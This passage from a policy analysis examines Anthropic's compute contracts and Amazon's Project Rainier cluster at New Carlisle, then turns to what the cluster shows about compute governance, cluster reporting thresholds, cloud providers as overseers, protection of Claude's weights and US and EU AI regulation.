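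These sums can't be added together, because some are minimums, some are maximums and some may overlap. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and notes that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Zinner reports another $125–150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its table of contractual commitments. Two weeks before it signed with Amazon, Anthropic (2026) announced the new TPU capacity with Google and Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, and described the deal as its largest compute commitment so far.

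Evidence for the smaller deals is thinner. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed source. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* reports that AMD will also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, so Amazon is not the only supplier investing in Anthropic to win its business. The list is also incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found an $11.6 billion commitment to the cloud company Akamai that appears in Akamai's filings but not in Anthropic's prospectus.

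SpaceXAI's contract is unusual because it provides a lot of capacity quickly but does little to guarantee that Anthropic can keep it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, citing SpaceX's filing, reports that Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, an existing 300 MW data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's average minimum annual payment to Amazon. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. Zinner reports that the total bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month, and that from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, could then take away a large part of Anthropic's computing capacity within months.

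Outsiders know much less about how much capacity Anthropic has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it had at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. About 500,000 of the H100-equivalents were at New Carlisle, so that campus may have supplied up to half of Anthropic's compute. Epoch also cites outside forecasts of 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, most of which Anthropic would have to add during that year.

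### A rival to Nvidia, or dependence on a few giants

Rainier could ease some concerns about concentration. Trainium gives Nvidia another serious competitor, and Anthropic has become one of the leading AI companies without being part of Google, Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic's suppliers have bought large stakes in it but have little formal control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect most of the board. Amazon can't own more than 12% of Anthropic, or Google more than 14.99%, though Zinner notes that each can waive its own limit.

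Epoch also estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used about 15–20% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. With xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. New Carlisle alone had about 3% of the total.

Ownership is more concentrated. Epoch estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, while Anthropic and OpenAI rented most of theirs. Anthropic warns in its filing that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about its business that help them compete (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Amazon already competes with Anthropic. It sells OpenAI's models alongside Claude on Bedrock, and in December 2026 it released its own large model, Ergo.

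Amazon nevertheless has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic supplied. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic's minimum spending is only about 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue. It is about 6% of the $184 billion in annualized sales that Amazon (2026) reported for AWS. Amazon has far more to lose as an investor. It valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend. That valuation is uncertain, because part of the stake is in notes that Amazon valued at $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did on the same day. But even if the stake were worth much less, it would be irrational for Amazon to cripple Anthropic in order to help Ergo.

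Anthropic depends less on Amazon than it did when Rainier opened. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is about 12% of its $900.9 billion in obligations. Forlini describes software, developed over years, that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs or AMD GPUs. The software should help Anthropic bargain over new contracts, but it is less useful in an emergency. Code that Anthropic's engineers wrote for Trainium won't run on other chips, and the company would struggle to replace a million accelerators at short notice when it is already buying expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic also needs the cloud companies to reach customers. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

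Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct to become more independent. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. But the programme creates a new dependence on Broadcom. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in Anthropic's debt in place of rent. The debt normally carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to what it owes instead of paying in cash.

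The optimistic reading is therefore right about chips, since Anthropic can now choose among four kinds of accelerator and Nvidia has to compete for its business. It is less convincing about control of computing capacity, because almost every alternative to Amazon is another very large company, and several compete with Anthropic or own part of it. In the near term, the risk of a supplier taking over Anthropic seems smaller than the risk of suppliers selling it less capacity, or charging more, when compute is scarce.

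The balance could also shift towards the AI labs. In an illustration from Epoch, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, which gives them about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch doubts that such growth can continue without an extraordinary acceleration of the whole economy. If it did continue, the suppliers would depend heavily on two customers.

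### What the competition authorities found

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed its review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic without deciding whether the partnership harmed competition. It could investigate further only if Anthropic had more than £70 million in UK sales, or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK. It found that neither condition held.

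Anthropic is now far larger. The UK has raised the sales threshold to £100 million, but that is about 0.2% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. A new case would still be difficult, because the CMA would have to show that Amazon has material influence over Anthropic's policy. In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google did not have such influence, and it would probably reach the same conclusion about Amazon, which has no votes.

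In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. The cloud companies' investments gave them various rights to share revenue, to be consulted and to limit their partners' dealings with others, and required the AI companies to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for other companies to get computing capacity and engineers, make it expensive for AI companies to change suppliers, and give cloud companies valuable private information. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

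Anthropic's later contracts provide evidence both for and against the FTC staff's concern about changing suppliers. Anthropic has repeatedly signed with Amazon's competitors. But it has also promised to pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $276 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, so it can add new suppliers much more easily than it can leave the old ones. The staff also warned of a danger involving private information, which Anthropic's own filing now lists among the risks to its business.

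## What the cluster shows about governing AI through compute

The competition authorities treated Amazon's hold over Anthropic's computing capacity as a possible problem. Supporters of *compute governance*, which means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres it needs, see a use for that kind of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments struggle to restrict published algorithms and trained models because anyone can copy them easily. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies supply them. Large numbers of chips are also easy to detect, since they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can measure the chips' capacity, and whoever holds them can stop others from using them.

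New Carlisle tests this argument at a much larger scale than its proponents had in mind. Workers began clearing the land five days before Sastry and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2024. The paper described AI supercomputers as using up to dozens of megawatts, and cited an AWS system of 20,000 H100s that needed a little over 25 MW. New Carlisle now has about 40 times that much power.

Rainier slightly weakens the point that AI chips come from few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%, and Trainium gives AI companies another option. But the Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Trainium and Nvidia's leading chips, so manufacturing is as concentrated as before. As long as Amazon keeps Trainium in its own data centres, a regulator could ask one company where all the chips are. That will get harder if Amazon starts selling the chips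 to others at the end of 2027, as it plans.

### Finding the cluster

Epoch AI can track sites like New Carlisle without any cooperation from their owners. According to its *Methodology*, after *The New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land. They recognised Amazon's campuses because the buildings looked like the ones in Indiana.

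Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in these images. Cooling is usually the most useful. Researchers count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, which is close to the power the computers use. When it launched its database in 2025, Epoch AI named cooling equipment as a key reason large sites are hard to hide.

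Amazon's standard buildings at New Carlisle have no obvious cooling equipment outside, and Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover them, so Epoch relies more on permits there. Because diesel generators pollute the air, Amazon has to apply for permits that list their number and size. Companies often buy enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, but Epoch warns that this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centres.

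Epoch then converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

Epoch's figures for New Carlisle imply about 500 watts per Trainium2 chip, or about 870 watts after applying the factor of 1.74 for the rest of the server and the other computing equipment. At that rate, the estimated 398 MW for the first seven buildings would power about 457,000 chips. This is about 9% below the figure of about 500,000 given by AWS's chief executive. The estimates are close, but this isn't a blind test, because Epoch has since used his statement to confirm its figures.

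The method can also produce large errors. Epoch once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Its dates are rough too, because it usually infers them from when the roofs were finished. Epoch estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%). Smaller sites are easy to miss. A government could do better, since it has its own satellites and can demand records.

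Even a perfect satellite image wouldn't show whether the chips are training a new Claude or answering questions with an old one, and Albergotti reported that Anthropic switches some chips between the two every day. Epoch often can't tell who uses a data centre, or how much of it, because the rental agreements are secret. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre isn't enough to identify the models inside. A regulator also needs information from the owner or the developer.

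### Counting operations

Several laws use the number of operations that went into training a model to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. Suppose that the half a million chips of October 2025 all worked on one training run with 16-bit numbers, at 40% of their peak speed, which is an assumption:

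500,000 × 667 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second

Running together, Rainier's chips would pass the EU's compute threshold in about 21 hours and California's in about 9 days. With 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use, both times would fall by about half. Anthropic may never have used so many chips for one run, but a tenth of them would pass California's threshold in about 12 weeks. Any serious attempt to train a leading model on Rainier would therefore cross both thresholds, so they do little to distinguish one such model from another.

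Measuring a particular model's total compute is harder than measuring the cluster. Under SB 53, that total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Reinforcement learning is hard to measure from outside because it looks much like inference. Anthropic also uses several suppliers, so Amazon might see only part of the work, and only Anthropic can add up the total.

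Another approach is to make companies report the cluster itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, would have required companies to tell the US government the location and computing power of their largest clusters. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order applied to machines in a single data centre with a combined peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, if the network between them was faster than 100 gigabits a second. Amazon's EFA network provides 200 gigabits a second per chip, so Rainier meets the network condition.

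Whether Rainier meets the other condition depends on what counts as a single data centre, which the order didn't define:

| What counts as the data centre | Peak 8-bit operations per second | Above 10²⁰? |
|---|---|---|
| One of the first seven buildings, if the chips are split evenly | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ | No |
| One of the two newest buildings (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| The first seven buildings together | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
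| The whole campus in October 2026 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Yes |

It is more natural to count the whole campus as one data centre, as Epoch AI generally does with buildings less than about 10 km apart, so Amazon would probably have had to report New Carlisle. But if each building counted as a separate data centre, Amazon could have opened the first stage of Rainier without reporting any of it. The definition is poor because it leaves doubt about a cluster six times over the limit.

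The campus reading still has a gap, because a company could spread a cluster over several towns, perhaps just to find enough electricity, and keep each site below the line. The gap wouldn't matter for Rainier, since the campus in Canton, Mississippi, is also well above 10²⁰ by Epoch's estimate. Sastry and colleagues better define a cluster as any compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart.

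### Amazon as an overseer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments oversee AI, much as banks must check their customers and help stop money laundering. The companies would protect the models on their computers, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal covers only the largest AI workloads.

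Amazon could do much of the record keeping with information it already has, since it needs to know how many chips Anthropic uses, and for how long, to bill it. Heim and colleagues think that these records and basic technical measurements would probably let a cloud company estimate the operations used and tell large-scale training from inference, without reading the customer's code or data. But Amazon couldn't check which texts Anthropic trained on, or whether Anthropic had run a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing*, which protects data while a computer processes it, will eventually let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their code or data.

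The growth of reinforcement learning may have made training harder to distinguish from inference since 2024. Heim and colleagues had already listed deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem for their method, but it could now also misclassify the work of a customer who is doing ordinary reinforcement learning and not trying to evade it.

Privacy is a serious objection even if Amazon never looks at Claude's weights. Records of when Anthropic trains, and on how many chips, would be valuable to the Amazon employees who work on its competing model, Ergo. A regulator could require Amazon to keep those records from them, but would then have to check that Amazon complied.

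Amazon's stake in Anthropic creates the opposite problem, because reporting a violation could reduce the value of Amazon's own investment. Heim and colleagues anticipate close ties like these, and say that an AI company shouldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. Banks also make money from the customers they have to report, so governments punish banks that fail to report them. Amazon would need to face similar penalties, and a regulator would need other evidence, such as electricity records, to compare with Amazon's reports.

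Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal in Rainier's case, and Amazon would be better suited to keeping records. Amazon owns the chips and can easily disconnect them, but the same chips serve Claude to customers, so switching off a building to stop one training run could also interrupt a service that many businesses depend on. Anthropic could also move some of the work to Google or another supplier unless the government ordered all the suppliers to stop at once.

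### Who can reach Claude's weights

Claude's weights have to be in the chips' memory when the chips run the model. Amazon owns the servers and operates the buildings, so its technicians, and anyone else it lets in, can physically reach the hardware. That access doesn't necessarily let them copy the weights. AWS says the system underlying its servers gives its staff no way to log in and read a customer's memory. This is reassuring about ordinary staff access, but less so about a skilled attacker who can physically reach the hardware.

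Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) sets out the security the company promises for its more capable models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 standard, which includes protecting model weights from theft. Anthropic adopted the standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, a later version of the policy keeps at least this level of protection for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever Anthropic's competitors do.

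Critics and Anthropic disagree about whether the promise covers cloud companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* says that ASL-3 is supposed to withstand corporate espionage teams, and argues that this includes teams at the companies that host the weights. The post concludes that Anthropic is probably breaking its own policy, because it probably couldn't stop Amazon, Google or Microsoft from taking the weights.

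An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was outside the policy. About a week before it announced the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic had changed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It also excluded insiders working for a state. The critic answered that Amazon's staff aren't Anthropic's insiders in any normal sense. The employee then said they had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, which wouldn't describe most of Amazon's staff either.

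The critic has the better reading of the policy, because it treats partners' data centres separately from insiders and requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard there. If the exclusion of insiders covered every cloud employee, the promise would be much weaker than it sounds. But this argument is about what Anthropic promised, and doesn't show that anyone could easily steal the weights from New Carlisle. Amazon has little reason to try, since a theft would endanger its own investment. A single employee working for a foreign government seems a more realistic danger, and the ASL-3 promise may not cover that on either reading.

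### Duties for the developer and for the owner

The main American AI laws place their duties on developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from theft. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Amazon may have the same duties if Ergo used enough compute, but as Ergo's developer rather than as Rainier's owner.

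Anthropic has to answer for security in buildings it doesn't control. The EU's AI Act explicitly requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to protect the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model. Anthropic can meet such a duty only through its contracts with Amazon.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the owners of clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. It used the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁰ operations a second, but did not require the machines to be in a single data centre, so it would not have mattered whether New Carlisle counted as one data centre or seven.

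Congress was considering three major AI proposals in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate and block dangerous models. One bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These measures also mainly concern developers and their models.

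The owner of the chips has the clearest duties under export law. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet wasn't an export. Suppliers now need a licence to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

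The rule covers Trainium2. US export controls measure a chip by its *total processing performance*, which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For Trainium2 that is 667 × 16, or about 10,700, more than twice the 4,800 at which the strictest controls on data-centre chips begin. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a large amount of compute at a combined total of 12 million. About 1,120 Trainium2 chips, or 18 UltraServers, would reach it.

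The rule doesn't affect Rainier, because its known sites are in the United States and Anthropic is an American company. Amazon would need a licence to fill a data centre in Malaysia with Trainium2 for a large Chinese customer. For foreign customers, the rule adds up data centres that share work over a network, so Amazon couldn't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among several sites. But no federal rule requires Amazon to report a cluster it runs in the United States for Anthropic, however large.

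BIS had earlier tried to go further. In its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, it warned cloud companies that they could be aiding a violation of the law if they helped certain foreign companies train models whose weights were under export control. BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the controls on model weights.

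The government's voluntary commitments don't fill the gap in the United States. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies had agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so Amazon is not included.
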